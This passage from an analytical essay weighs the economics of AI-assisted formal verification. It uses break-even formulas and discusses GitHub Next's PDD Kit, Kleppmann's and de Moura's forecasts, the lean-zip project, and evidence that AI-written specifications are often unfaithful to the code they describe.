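Fixed costs may matter even more to newcomers. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) cites surveys in which experts named a lack of training, poorly maintained academic tools, poor integration with industrial processes and a steep learning curve as the top barriers. A company bears most of the resulting costs before it verifies its first unit. Cheaper attempts don't reduce these costs unless AI agents also make the expertise unnecessary.

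GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, developed the prototype *PDD Kit* (2026) with Microsoft Research to try to do that. A team answers questions about what the software should do, and the tool records the answers in a plain-language document. For example, the document may state that only administrators' accounts may receive administrator tokens. Two reviewers must approve it. The tool turns the parts it can formalise into contracts for Verus, which checks the agent's Rust code against them. Tests cover the rest, such as calls to an outside cryptography library.

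PDD Kit replaces line-by-line review, which is part of v, with a review of the team's intentions, which is part of s. It saves time only if the review of intentions is shorter than the line-by-line review by more than the time the attempts take. GitHub Next charts how it expects people's use of time to change, but labels the chart "illustrative, not measured".

### Whether AI makes proof economical

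Kleppmann argues that companies rarely use proof because, for most systems, they expect bugs to cost less than proving their absence, and that AI could reverse this by making proofs much cheaper. The seL4 proof took between a quarter and half a person-day per line, or 100 to 200 hours for a 50-line unit. At that rate, the gate would take more time than it saved even if the proof replaced all 40 hours of conventional work. If each attempt takes one hour, the gate breaks even at 35%, so Kleppmann's argument holds for expensive software.

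Even if proof attempts cost nothing, the break-even rate would fall only from 35% to 30%, whereas halving the cost of the specification would reduce it to 20%.

Kleppmann also expects proof to become mainstream, which is harder to reconcile with the low verification costs of ordinary software. The missing benefit may be the bugs that a proof prevents. Let b be the average value of the prevented bugs per accepted unit. The gate then wins when

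a(fv + b) > kg + s.

For an ordinary unit with v = 10 hours, f = 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 80%, b has to exceed 3.75 hours. That seems plausible for code with many users. But as Kleppmann notes, users often suffer the consequences of bugs, so a developer may leave much of b out of the calculation.

Even a failed proof can be valuable if it exposes a bug. Bernardi and colleagues describe an Amazon team that modelled a replication protocol and found a fault that took 35 steps to trigger. Fixing it before implementation saved about two months on a four-month project, and such savings don't depend on the acceptance rate.

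Leo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, arguing that verified code generation could shorten certification in aerospace, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. If cost falls in proportion to time, cutting two years to eight weeks means removing 92% of the work. Proofs would have to replace at least that share even if the specifications took no effort to write and the checker accepted everything. DO-333 leaves target testing and requirements reviews in place, so this forecast looks far too optimistic under current rules.

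De Moura's case is stronger for code that changes often. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program whose specification requires decompression to restore the original data. AI agents optimised it repeatedly, and the proof had to succeed after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. The project could reuse the specification for every change, so the work of writing it was spread over a growing number of changes.

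Once proofs take little effort, the specification is the bottleneck, as Tolmach and Klaus argue. They have a commercial interest in that view, but the illustrative example supports it, where the specification accounts for six of the seven hours.

They also cite evidence that AI can't yet be trusted to write specifications alone. In one benchmark, models described real systems in TLA+ with almost perfect syntax, but their descriptions scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe a particular program that uses the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. In another study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, and 89.5% of them compiled but only 60.5% were faithful.

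Suppose only 60% of accepted proofs have a faithful specification, and reviewers discard the rest. With f = 0.5, the break-even acceptance rate rises from 35% to 58%. With f = 0.2, the gate can't break even at any acceptance rate. If the reviewers miss the bad specifications, the team will skip tests it needed, and the cost may be much higher than any saving in the formula.

Kleppmann agrees that the challenge will move to specifications, but considers writing one much quicker than writing a proof by hand. Once agents write the proofs, it matters more whether a specification costs less than the work it replaces. Certified projects have an advantage because they already pay people to write and review detailed requirements. An ordinary project often has no such document, so it has to pay for the whole specification, and it spends less on conventional verification that a proof could replace.
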